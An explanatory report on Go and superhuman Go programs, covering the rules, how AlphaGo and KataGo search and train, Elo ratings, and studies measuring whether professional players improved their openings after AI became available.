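# Human Go players and superhuman Go programs: better human play, and the strategies that beat the machines

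## What do you need to know about Go and Go programs?

Go is an ancient Chinese board game for two players, one with black stones and one with white. Each tries to surround more of the board than the opponent. China, Japan and South Korea have professional players, ranked from 1 dan up to 9 dan. Computers played Go badly for decades, and the best programs were still no better than strong amateurs when Google's AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Korean 9-dan with 18 world titles. The best programs since then have been superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. People disagree about whether the word should also mean that no human can find a way to beat them.

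People kept playing Go after programs became far better at it than they were, and they could now study how the programs play. This report covers whether people became better at the game, and whether a person can still beat a program or at least catch its mistakes. To follow the research on either topic, you need to know some of the rules and how the programs work, because researchers use the programs to grade human moves as well as to play against.

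### The rules

A full-sized board has 19 lines in each direction, which makes 361 intersections, or points. The players take turns placing one stone on an empty point, starting with Black. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them and take them off the board.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. When the opponent fills the last one, the stone is captured and removed from the board. Suppose Black holds the points above, below and to the left of a lone white stone in the middle of the board. Black can capture it by playing on the right, its one remaining liberty. If White plays there first, the two white stones form a connected string, which shares its liberties and can only be captured as a whole. The string has three liberties,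 all next to the new stone, so Black now needs three more moves to capture it. Players use the word "group" more loosely, for several strings close together that belong to one side.

A player may not put a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. This rule makes some groups impossible to capture. If a black string surrounds one empty point and white stones fill every other point next to the string, the empty point is its last liberty, so White may play there and capture the whole string. If the string surrounds two separate empty points instead, White would have to fill both, but the first stone would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the rule forbids it. Players call these enclosed spaces eyes. A group with two eyes is safe for the rest of the game. A group that cannot make two eyes or escape past living enemy stones is dead, and nobody needs to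 spend moves capturing it. It is harder to judge two opposing groups that block each other's escape when neither has two eyes. The players often race to fill each other's liberties, though sometimes neither can safely attack and both groups stay on the board.

The ko rule stops players from capturing and recapturing the same single stone forever. A player must move elsewhere before retaking it.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The players then remove the dead stones and count. Under the territory scoring in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, a player gets one point for each empty point inside their own territory and one for each stone captured. In its small-board example, Black has 15 points of territory and one prisoner, for a total of 16, and White wins with 17. Chinese rules count a player's stones on the board plus the empty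 points they surround, and almost always produce the same winner. Programs mostly train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a strict variant of the Chinese rules. Players can't remove dead stones by agreement under these rules, so every stone still on the board after the two passes counts as alive.

Black moves first, an advantage worth about 7 points, so White receives compensation called komi. Tournaments often set komi at 7.5 because the half point rules out a draw. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and may place up to nine handicap stones before White's first move. Each amateur grade of difference is worth one stone, so a player three grades weaker takes three stones.

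### How a program chooses a move

No computer can play Go by working through every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences. The paper introduced AlphaGo, which reduced the search with two neural networks (very large adjustable formulas that a computer fits to examples). The policy network gives every legal move in a position a probability, so that the program can concentrate on a few plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, as a single number, so that the program can judge a line of play without following it to the end of the game. Go players call this number the win rate and express it as a percentage.

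The first policy network learned from 30 million positions in games on KGS, an online Go server, and it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time in positions it had not been trained on. When the value network was trained on whole human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same outcome. It was therefore trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself.

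The program uses the two networks in a tree search. It follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position, and uses the result to update its estimate for every move along the line. Then it starts again from the current position. Each round counts as one visit (some papers write "playout" or "simulation"), and a program may make hundreds, thousands or millions of visits before it plays a move.

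Which line should the next visit follow? Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source program that descends from AlphaGo's design. At each step the search takes the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here V is the average estimate so far of the positions that follow the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits it has had, and T is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point. Suppose there are only two candidates. Move A has had 80 visits, with an average of 0.60 and a probability of 0.6. Move B has had 20, with an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.4. The formula gives about 0.68 for A and 0.76 for B, so the next visit goes to B, even though B has the lower average. As B collects visits its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A unless B's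 average improves. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

Go programs play much better when they search more, so a claim about "KataGo" means little without the number of visits, which measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes a program trained to attack KataGo, estimates that without search, KataGo's best network at the time played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than any human.

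### Self-play

AlphaGo started out by imitating people. Its successor AlphaGo Zero did without them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one with two outputs, set it to random values and had it play against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Every position in those games then became a training example with two targets: the share of visits each move had received, and the eventual winner. Training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

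(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and the network's forecast v. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p get closer to the search's visit shares π. The third is a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large.

Training the network on the results of search works because search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to suggest those moves immediately, the next search starts from better suggestions, and the loop repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then came to prefer some that were unknown to professionals. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are chases that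 can run across the whole board and that human beginners meet very early.

The value output learns from self-play, so a win rate of 80 percent is a forecast for a game between two copies of the program. Two humans playing from the same position might well have different chances. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) use such estimates to grade professionals' moves in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*. They warn that the exact interpretation is subtler than the phrase "win probability" suggests, but they keep the phrase because Go players use it.

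### Elo ratings

Players and programs alike have Elo ratings, a scale that first served chess. Only differences on it carry meaning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, two players with equal ratings each have a 0.5 probability of winning. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's probability to 0.76, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91. A lead of 230 points gives 0.79. Silver and colleagues equate that lead roughly with one amateur dan grade on KGS, and so with about one handicap stone between amateurs.

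The formula also converts results into rating differences. In one of Wu's tests, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook. That score of 0.60 corresponds to a lead of 69 points, with a margin of error of 36 points, so the size of a modest lead is still quite uncertain even after 400 games.

A rating depends on the pool of opponents used to calculate it, so ratings from a tournament among programs can't be compared directly with those of human professionals. Elo also gives each player a single number, which cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This limitation hardly matters among ordinary Go players, but it matters a good deal for a program whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent.

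### The matches of 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol was a much stronger player than Fan. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records his five games against AlphaGo, played in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 under Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5, no handicap, and two hours for each side before overtime. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. Lee won the fourth, helped by move 78 (counting both players' moves), which the American commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan, called brilliant.

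The move people remember best came in the second game, when AlphaGo, as Black, played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play there. Google put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui told Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching". On DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo*, Lee says he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind. AlphaGo could choose such a move even though, in the published version, its search took its first suggestions from a network that had learned to predict human moves. A move that humans almost never play starts with a tiny P in the search, but it can still collect the most visits if the program keeps rating the positions after it highly.

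Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, faced a newer version, AlphaGo Master, in Wuzhen on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. He lost 0–3, the first game by half a point and the other two by resignation. Ratings from DeepMind's own tournament among programs show how quickly the versions were moving:

| Version | Known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
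| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

The last two rows allow a rough check on the formula. The 327-point gap predicts a score of 87 percent for AlphaGo Zero against Master, and it scored 89 percent in their match, which was played at a much slower pace than the tournament. Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, and its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program.

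### Programs that anyone could run

After the last game in Seoul, Redmond said that AlphaGo could become a huge study tool for professionals once they could play it at home. They never got to do so, and mainly had records of its games to study. Shin and colleagues emphasize how much more an open-source program offers than a record of moves. Players can set up any position and see its win rate, how much a different move would have lowered it, and what the program would have played in reply.

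The first such program in their account is Leela Zero, which the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto modelled on the published description of AlphaGo Zero. Version 0.1 is dated 25 October 2017, a week after Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the original in *AlphaGo Zero*. According to the notes in Leela Zero's *Releases*, the first version required a separate file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how well the network plays. No such weights were available, according to Leela Zero's own description, so volunteers had to produce them through self-play on their own computers, with a tool that first appeared on 15 November. The software was therefore public in October 2017, but people could not learn from a strong version of it until later.

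KataGo followed in February 2019, when David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, first posted his paper. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, and the program became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which side would own each point on the board. This speeds up training because the network gets feedback about where it misjudged a position as well as about who won. Later networks were trained for much longer, over 15,000 processor-days by the time Wang and colleagues were choosing a program to attack. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest program available to the public and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

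## Did professionals play better after AlphaGo, and by how much?

Professionals have played better openings since about 2017. Three studies used programs to grade moves from older and newer games, and by that measure the average opening move improved by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of win rate. There is far less evidence of improvement after the opening, and one competitive player argues that AI has had very little effect on how well people play.

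Game results alone can't show whether professionals have improved, or by how much, because professionals mostly play each other and every game has a loser even if everyone gets better. Elo ratings have the same problem because they only measure differences between players in the pool. To compare a game from 2015 with one from 2019, researchers need a fixed standard, such as a single version of a Go program.

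### How a program grades a move

Shin and colleagues introduced a measure called the Human-AI Gap in 2020. They gave a program each position from a game between two people and let it choose a move. The program then estimated the win rate after its own choice and after the move the person actually played, both from that person's side of the board:

Human-AI Gap = W(program's move) − W(human's move)

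Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, turned the scale around so that higher numbers mean better play. They called the result the Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

DQI = 100 − [W(program's move) − W(human's move)]

Suppose White is to move, and the program's preferred move would leave White with a win rate of 54 percent. White plays somewhere else, and the program now gives White 51.5 percent. The gap is 2.5 percentage points and the index is 97.5. If White had found the program's move, the gap would have been 0 and the index 100. (Below, a "point" means a percentage point of win rate, unless the text mentions territory or Elo.)

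The gap distinguishes a harmless alternative from a blunder, which matters in the opening, where several moves are often almost equally good. Counting how often people play the program's favourite move would be simpler, but both would then look equally bad.

A program used to grade human play has to be stronger than the players. If it were only as good as they are, a disagreement could just as easily be the program's mistake, and it couldn't accurately grade play better than its own. Go programs are easily strong enough. Facebook AI (2019) reported that a prototype of its program ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and that many moves by even the best professionals were suboptimal. The program's ability to predict professionals' moves stopped improving in the first tenth of its training, while its strength kept rising. So a strong program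 doesn't rate a move highly just because professionals usually play it.

In 2020, Shin and colleagues checked whether the grades are related to winning, using nearly a million moves from the first 150 of each game. The average gap was 3.43 points for the eventual winners and 3.88 for the losers. Winners should have a smaller gap if the grades measure good play, but the difference is small compared with how much the gap varies from one move to the next. The gap was also unusually small in a game where a professional later admitted to using a program.

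The measure is harder to trust once players study with the program used to grade their moves. If Leela Zero overrates a certain corner sequence by two points, a professional who learns the sequence from it will get better grades from it without becoming any harder to beat. Two of the three studies graded moves with Leela Zero and the third used KataGo. If the studies agree, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of one program. It could still come from an error that both programs share, since both learned through self-play with designs based on AlphaGo's. The best safeguard is to look at the results of games between people, which don't depend on a program's grades.

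Win rate is also a flawed unit because, as the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale points out in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, it doesn't rise and fall in proportion to territory. On an empty board, their home computer gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44 percent with a komi of 6.5, so one point of territory changes the win rate by 16 points when the game is close. A player who is already down to 10 percent can't lose 16 points. The same mistake therefore lowers the win rate more in an even game than in a lopsided one, and most games are lopsided by the end. Comparing openings from 2015 with openings from 2019 is fairly safe, but comparing openings with endgames is much less safe.

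### Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020

The 2020 study used Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves played by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The mean loss per move was 3.49 points, but the median was only 1.68, because a minority of large mistakes raised the mean. A quarter of the moves lost less than 0.4 points.

The gap was small at the start of a game, grew as the fighting began, and shrank again towards the end. Shin and colleagues suggest that early moves are easier because the stones hardly affect each other yet, and late moves because few sensible options remain. The win-rate scale probably exaggerates the improvement at the end, when many games are nearly decided.

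They then compared three periods. The first ended with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The second lasted until the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and during it professionals had only the records of AlphaGo's games. In the third, professionals could use open-source programs. The average gap barely changed between the first period and the second. It fell clearly in the third, but only for moves 1 to 50. For moves 51 to 140, the averages for the first and third periods coincide.

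Such averages could mislead if stronger players happened to play more games in some months than in others. To deal with this, Shin and colleagues calculated each player's average gap over the first 50 moves in each month, and fitted the model

gap = player effect + month effect + error

The player effect accounts for how well each person usually plays, so the month effects show whether the same people played better or worse than usual. The month effects changed little while AlphaGo's games were the only material, then declined gradually after October 2017.

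This is still a before-and-after comparison, and something else might have changed in late 2017. To partly control for that, Shin and colleagues compared players who were free to use the programs with players who were doing military service when the programs appeared and went without them for at least six months. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in the army could play at most one tournament game a month, and they had little time to study and no powerful computer to run a program on.

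The conscripts showed no significant improvement. After the open-source release, the gap for players with access fell by 0.28 points relative to the conscripts' gap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.46. Military service itself might have held the conscripts back, so the researchers ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before the programs were available. The difference was 0.08 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18, and was not statistically significant.

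For the months between AlphaGo's match and the open-source release, the estimated benefit of being out of the army was 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.34, so it includes the 0.28 found for the later period. The military comparison is good evidence that professionals learned something after October 2017, but it only weakly supports the claim that they had learned nothing before then.

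### Did players need to see the machine's reasoning?

Shin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people learn from a superhuman program when they can observe its reasoning, and that they learn little from its moves alone. In May 2017, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Professionals argued about what the moves were for, but they couldn't test their explanations on AlphaGo. With Leela Zero and a display program such as Lizzie, a player who thought a certain reply would refute the program's move could try it and see how the program responded.

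The program gives numbers and sequences of moves, which are reasoning only in a loose sense, and the player has to work out the reasons behind them. Access to the program is still probably much more useful than a game record. A move that works in one position may fail if a single stone is elsewhere, and a player who can change the position and run the program again can find out which stone matters.

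Other explanations fit the timing equally well. For example, professionals may still have been learning from AlphaGo's self-play games, which came out only five months before Leela Zero. Players need time to test new openings, use them in tournaments and copy them from each other, so some of the improvement in 2018 might have happened even if nobody had released an open-source program.

Professionals also gained an opponent that was stronger than any human and available at any hour. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found no improvement in professional play after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a weaker program with an Elo rating just below 2,000 on a scale where the best humans had about 3,800. Extra practice alone is therefore unlikely to have been enough to improve play, but extra practice against a superhuman opponent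 may have been.

A third possibility is that players benefited from feedback on their own games. Professionals used to replay their games together and debate which moves had been mistakes. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo, the Korean player ranked first in the world in 2020, as saying that this discussion "became almost meaningless" once programs could show the win rate after every move. A player can use a program this way without following its reasoning, by finding the moves where their win rate dropped sharply and practising those situations.

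Besides game records, DeepMind released a teaching tool called AlphaGo Teach in December 2017, less than two months after Leela Zero appeared. According to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017), the tool contained AlphaGo's analysis of the 6,000 most popular opening sequences, with a win rate for each possible play. It was not open source, and it covered only openings, where the improvement appeared. Professionals could therefore have learned from AlphaGo's own evaluations during the months that the 2020 study counts as the open-source period.

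The military comparison can't separate these explanations, because conscripts went without all of these at once. They also had less contact with colleagues who were learning the new openings. To show how much the extra information helps, a study would have to give some players only the program's moves and others the same moves with win rates and continuations.

### Openings since 1950

The 2020 study's data began only two years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so it couldn't show whether professionals had already been improving for decades. Two of its three authors worked with Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths on the 2023 study, which used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision.

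The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, because that is where the earlier research had found learning. The result therefore applies only to the part of the game where they already expected an improvement.

As before, they estimated how each player's moves in a given year compared with that player's usual standard. To their surprise, the trend was almost flat from 1950 to 2016. It then rose sharply. In a regression that also accounted for the player and the move number, the index was 0.598 higher after the arrival of superhuman programs. This figure applies to every move except the one in each game that first made its sequence new, which improved by more.

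An improvement of 0.6 is about a sixth of the mean gap of 3.49 points in the Korean study. The comparison is rough, because the Korean figure covers whole games and comes from a different program, but it suggests that professionals closed a noticeable part of the gap between their moves and the program's and that most of the gap remained. Across the whole period, they chose the program's preferred move about 40 percent of the time, so many of their moves had no room to improve.

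The flat trend before 2016 means that established professionals did not, on average, get much better at openings from one year to the next. Each generation may still have opened better than the last. If no individual improved over a career, all of that progress would appear in the model as differences between players, and the trend over the years would be flat. After 2016, established professionals did get better, and quickly. That is striking for people who had already spent their lives studying the game, whether or not earlier generations had improved too.

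### Which players gained the most?

Choi and colleagues studied 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. They used Leela Zero to grade 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from several countries. Their main measure is the average gap over the first 30 moves of a game, 15 per player, with the sign reversed.

Choi and colleagues chose a different starting date, February 2017. An update that month gave Leela, an earlier program by Leela Zero's programmer, a deep-learning method like AlphaGo's. They treat this version as the first public program stronger than the best professional. Before the update, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points per move in the first 30 moves. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less per move, a reduction of 30.5 percent.

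The improvement was gradual, which an average for the whole period doesn't show. Before the update, professionals had been improving by 0.007 points per quarter. When Choi and colleagues let the improvement after the update grow over time in their model, they estimated it at only 0.22 points in the first quarter and as much as 1.3 points later. The slow start is consistent with Shin and colleagues' finding that little had changed by October 2017, so the two studies disagree less than their starting dates suggest.

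Players also made fewer serious errors. Choi and colleagues counted moves that lowered the player's win rate by 10 points or more, and found 33.7 percent fewer after the update. The drop in win rate from the player's worst move shrank by 21.9 percent. These figures must describe the opening, although the paper refers to the whole game. The average worst move lowered the win rate by only 5.7 points, while in the Korean study a quarter of all moves lowered it by more than 4.5. Errors of 10 points or more were therefore already rare in the opening, and they fell from about one in every six games to one in every nine.

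Nobody recorded how much each professional used the programs, so Choi and colleagues compared younger players, who were likely to have used them more, with older ones. They divided the players at the median age, 27, and found that the younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older half. The two groups had followed the same trend before February 2017, which makes it less likely that the younger players improved more simply because they were maturing. When the researchers divided the players into three age groups, the youngest gained the most and the oldest the least.

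Similarly, Chinese and Korean professionals improved significantly more than Japanese ones. AlphaGo had played its matches in South Korea and China, where it made up a share of Google searches more than 20 times as large as in Japan. An expert told the researchers that many people in Japan regard Go as an art form, which may have slowed the use of programs there.

Every group in these comparisons used the programs, including older and Japanese professionals, so the differences between groups understate the full effect. The figure of 0.756 may overstate it, because it includes anything else that helped professionals after February 2017. Even so, an unrelated change is unlikely to have helped the young more than the old, and Chinese and Korean players more than Japanese ones, with no sign of a difference between the age groups beforehand.

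Both stronger and weaker professionals improved, as even the best still played far below the programs' level and had plenty to learn from them. Players in the top tenth reduced their average loss by up to 44.8 percent, and those in the bottom fifth by up to 49.3 percent.

### Did better openings make players stronger?

tuesdaybornwhale accepts that the grades went up, but thinks that they mean little. A game lasts about 240 moves if nobody resigns. In the first 60, strong players mostly follow corner sequences that they know by heart, and tuesdaybornwhale makes only five to ten real decisions in that part of a typical tournament game. The opening almost never decides who wins. If professionals improved there and nowhere else, they probably learned some of the program's favourite patterns without understanding the game any better. On this view, AI has had a minimal effect on human performance.

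The Korean data show a clear improvement in professionals' play up to move 50 and no visible improvement from move 51 to move 140, when much of the fighting takes place. The 2023 study, which covers only the first 60 moves, found improvement in each block of ten moves up to move 50.

Choi and colleagues repeated their comparison of younger and older players over longer and longer stretches of the game, each starting at move 1. The younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than the older players over the first 30 moves, and by 0.050 more over the first 180. If this extra gain had stopped completely at move 30, the average would have halved by move 60 and fallen to 0.034 by move 180. Choi and colleagues describe a gradual decline, and the final figure is above 0.034, so the younger players probably had some advantage after the opening as well, though it must have been small on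 average.

In Choi and colleagues' data, a player whose first 15 moves were one point better on average was 2.6 percentage points more likely to win. The average professional improved by 0.756 points per move, which would raise the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points against an equal opponent who had not improved. That is equivalent to a lead of about 14 Elo points.

By the program's estimates, the effect should be much bigger. A player who loses 0.756 fewer percentage points of win rate on each of 15 moves should be about 11 points ahead by move 30, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 80. Only around a sixth of that advantage turned into extra wins between people, which is not surprising given how much professionals lose later in the game. A Korean professional who made 108 moves in a game, losing an average of 3.49 points on each, gave up about 377 points in total, and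 so did the opponent. With losses that large, an 11-point lead after the opening can easily disappear.

The estimate of 14 Elo points is rough and may be too high. A player in good form might play both a better opening and a better middle game, and the regression would attribute the effect of both to the opening. But the estimate supports tuesdaybornwhale's main point, because the improvement researchers have measured in the opening is too small to have made professionals much stronger by itself.

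Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019, a rise of 5.4 percentage points. After Choi and colleagues accounted for who was playing whom, the rise in the younger players' chance of winning was 2.4 points, and better opening moves explained only about a fifth of that. The programs may also have helped the younger players later in the game, but some of them were teenagers in 2015 and might have gained on their elders anyway.

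Better openings could also help in ways that the opening grades don't measure. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* argues that top professionals who know the latest openings avoid larger mistakes and save valuable time during tournament games. They could spend that time on difficult decisions later. But if this made a big difference, the grades for the Korean professionals' moves after the opening should have improved, and they did not.

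All three studies graded moves by win rate, which could hide improvement in the middle game. If both players now open more accurately, more games should still be close at move 50. A mistake that loses one point of territory lowers the win rate more in a close game, as tuesdaybornwhale's komi example shows. Professionals might therefore be losing less territory in the middle game than they used to, even though the average gap in win rate has stayed the same. KataGo also estimates the final score, so a study could check this by measuring each mistake in points of territory.

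## Did players find new moves or copy the machine's?

Professionals probably both found new moves and copied the machine's, but we can't tell from their game records how much each contributed to their improvement. After 2016 they departed from previously recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game, and they also played better in whole-board positions that nobody could have memorised. But the moves that researchers counted as new explain only a few percent of the improvement, and players who had copied local patterns from a program would have produced much the same results. A small experiment with chess grandmasters tested more directly whether experts can learn ideas from a program and use them in new positions.

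### When does a game become new?

The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which introduced the Decision Quality Index, also measured how early each game departed from earlier ones. If an earlier game in the database began with the same nine moves, but none began with the same ten, move 10 is the game's novel move. Because the whole sequence has to match, a novel move may be an ordinary one that people have often played in other positions.

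Since their study stops at move 60, Shin and colleagues defined

Novelty Index = 60 − number of the novel move

In an example from Scientific American, a game with its novel move at move 9 has an index of 51, and a game with its novel move at move 15 has an index of 45, so an earlier novel move gives a higher index.

Professional games quickly diverge from earlier ones. In Shin and colleagues' data, more than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and 99 percent of games had diverged from all earlier recorded games by move 21. Kierulf (2017), in *Moves to Unique Game*, searched almost 90,000 professional games and found a somewhat later median, between moves 11 and 12. The difference is probably due in part to Kierulf comparing board positions, which players can reach by playing the same moves in a different order. By Kierulf's measure, the first two games between Ke Jie and AlphaGo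 were unique at moves 5 and 7. Only about 4 percent of the professional games were unique by move 5, and 16 percent by move 7.

The Novelty Index fell before superhuman programs arrived, as expected, because each new game has more earlier games to match. It rose sharply afterward. A second measure of novelty rose too. According to a translated press report in *AI makes humans better*, a discussion on a Go forum, 62 percent of games showed innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 percent did in 2018. Those percentages must be based on a stricter standard than whether a game contains a novel move, since nearly every game has one within 21 moves.

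A high index means that a game differs from past games, but current games may still resemble each other. Suppose 10,000 recorded games begin with opening A and only 50 begin with opening B. Programs then show that B is better, and every professional switches to it. Their games will leave the record sooner than before because so few old games begin with B, even though they are all following a machine's advice. So the rise in the index doesn't show whether players were inventing or copying.

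### How good were the new moves?

Shin and colleagues then asked whether novel moves had improved more than other moves. They fitted this model to 5,857,513 moves:

DQI = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel + player effect + move-number effect + error

"After" is 1 for moves played since superhuman programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the novel move in each game and 0 for every other move. The last coefficient, called an interaction, is how much more novel moves improved than other moves. Because of the move-number effect, the model compares a novel move at move 8 with other moves at move 8, not with moves from a harder stage of the game.

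Adding up the coefficients gives the average grade of each kind of move, in percentage points of win rate, compared with an ordinary move before the programs:

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Between 1950 and the arrival of superhuman Go programs, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage of the game. After the programs arrived, novel moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as other moves, but they were still 0.09 points worse.

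The regression can't show why they caught up. Professionals may have become better at judging unfamiliar moves during a game. Or they may have tried a move at home first, seen that the program's win rate barely changed, and saved it for a tournament. Before 2017, players had no comparable way to check whether a new move was bad. A player who tested a move this way may have thought of it, but relied partly on the program to judge it. If the program also suggested the move, the database would still record it as a human novelty.

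"Other moves" also include every graded move after a game's novel move. Half of all games leave the record before move 10, so a typical game has about 50 of these later moves. The model counts them all as not novel, even though each extends a sequence that nobody had recorded. It therefore compares the single move that leaves the record with a mixture of earlier and later moves, most of them later.

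### How much of the improvement can novelty explain?

The title of the 2023 paper states that superhuman AI can improve human decisions "by increasing novelty". The size of the effect makes this hard to accept. Each game has only one novel move by the paper's definition, so with 60 graded moves per game, novel moves make up about a sixtieth of the data. The average improvement over all moves is

0.598 + 0.515 / 60 ≈ 0.606

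and the part that comes from novel moves is

(0.598 + 0.515) / 60 ≈ 0.019

That is about 3 percent of the total. If novel moves had improved only as much as the others, the average improvement would have been 0.598 points instead of 0.606. Leaving the record earlier doesn't change this calculation, because a game has one novel move whether it departs at move 6 or move 12.

Novelty could have helped in ways the regression misses. A new move counts as novel only the first time somebody plays it. If it's good and a hundred other professionals adopt it, their improvement is counted under "other moves". So new ideas might account for much more than 3 percent of the improvement, but most players would then have improved by copying, and the first to play the move may have copied it from a program. Leaving the old sequences early might also have saved players from habitual mistakes later in the opening,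 though nobody has shown that it did.

Shin and colleagues are more cautious in the body of their paper than in its title. They write that novelty "may have" improved decisions, and they leave the causal link to future research. Later descriptions tend to drop that caution. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, cite the association as a sign that the technology let Go players devise unexplored strategies, "leading to improved gameplay". The evidence shows that novelty and quality rose in the same period and that novel moves became less risky. The data are public, so researchers could check whether a player's later moves are better in games that depart early from previously recorded play than in that player's other games.

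### Could players simply have memorised the moves?

Shin and colleagues considered whether professionals had memorised the program's moves without learning why they were good. Players might have memorised whole sequences from the start of the game, or the best move for each position they were likely to meet. The researchers ran several tests and concluded that memorisation can't be the only explanation for the rise in quality or in novelty. Some of the tests rule out much more than others.

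Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining 60 percent also improved after the programs arrived. They argue that these moves should not have improved if players had only memorised KataGo's choices.

This argument has two gaps. First, several opening moves are often nearly equal, so a professional might have memorised the choice of Leela Zero, or of a different version of KataGo, and the test would count it as the player's own. Second, memorisation can change which moves remain in the comparison. Suppose a player used to go wrong equally often in two kinds of position, losing 4 points in one and 1 point in the other, so that the average loss among moves that differ from the program's choice was 2.5 points. The player then memorises the program's answer to the first kind of position. Those moves now match the program's and drop out of the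 comparison, so the average loss among the rest falls to 1 point, even though the player has not improved at the second kind of position.

Professionals also improved on moves 21 to 50. By move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that no one had played before, so a player can't have memorised the right move for the whole board. The improvement is therefore good evidence that professionals weren't reciting complete openings.

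Players could still have been repeating memorised sequences in games that were new as a whole. They can use a memorised corner sequence whenever that corner is still open. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, compares a game from 1916 with one from 2017. The games differ from the fourth move on, but the same five-move sequence appears in the same corner of both, starting at move 8 in one and move 10 in the other. Similarly, a professional who has memorised a new corner sequence from a program can play it at move 30, even if the position on the rest of the board has never occurred before.

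Shin and colleagues also looked at replies to an opponent who had just left the program's preferred line. These replies improved too, even though a player who knew only that line would have had no prepared answer. But opponents leave the line very early. If every move had a 40 percent chance of matching the program's choice, all of the first five moves would match about 1 percent of the time. The real rate varies from move to move, but many departures must come while professionals still know the common alternatives and the standard answers. Anyone who studies with a program will also look at what happens when the opponent doesn't play the best move. The test therefore shows that players learned more than one main line, but not that they worked out their replies at the board.

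In one of two further tests, both on novelty, the researchers kept only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game after the programs arrived. As with the test of quality, players could have taken some of those moves from another program or from KataGo's second choice.

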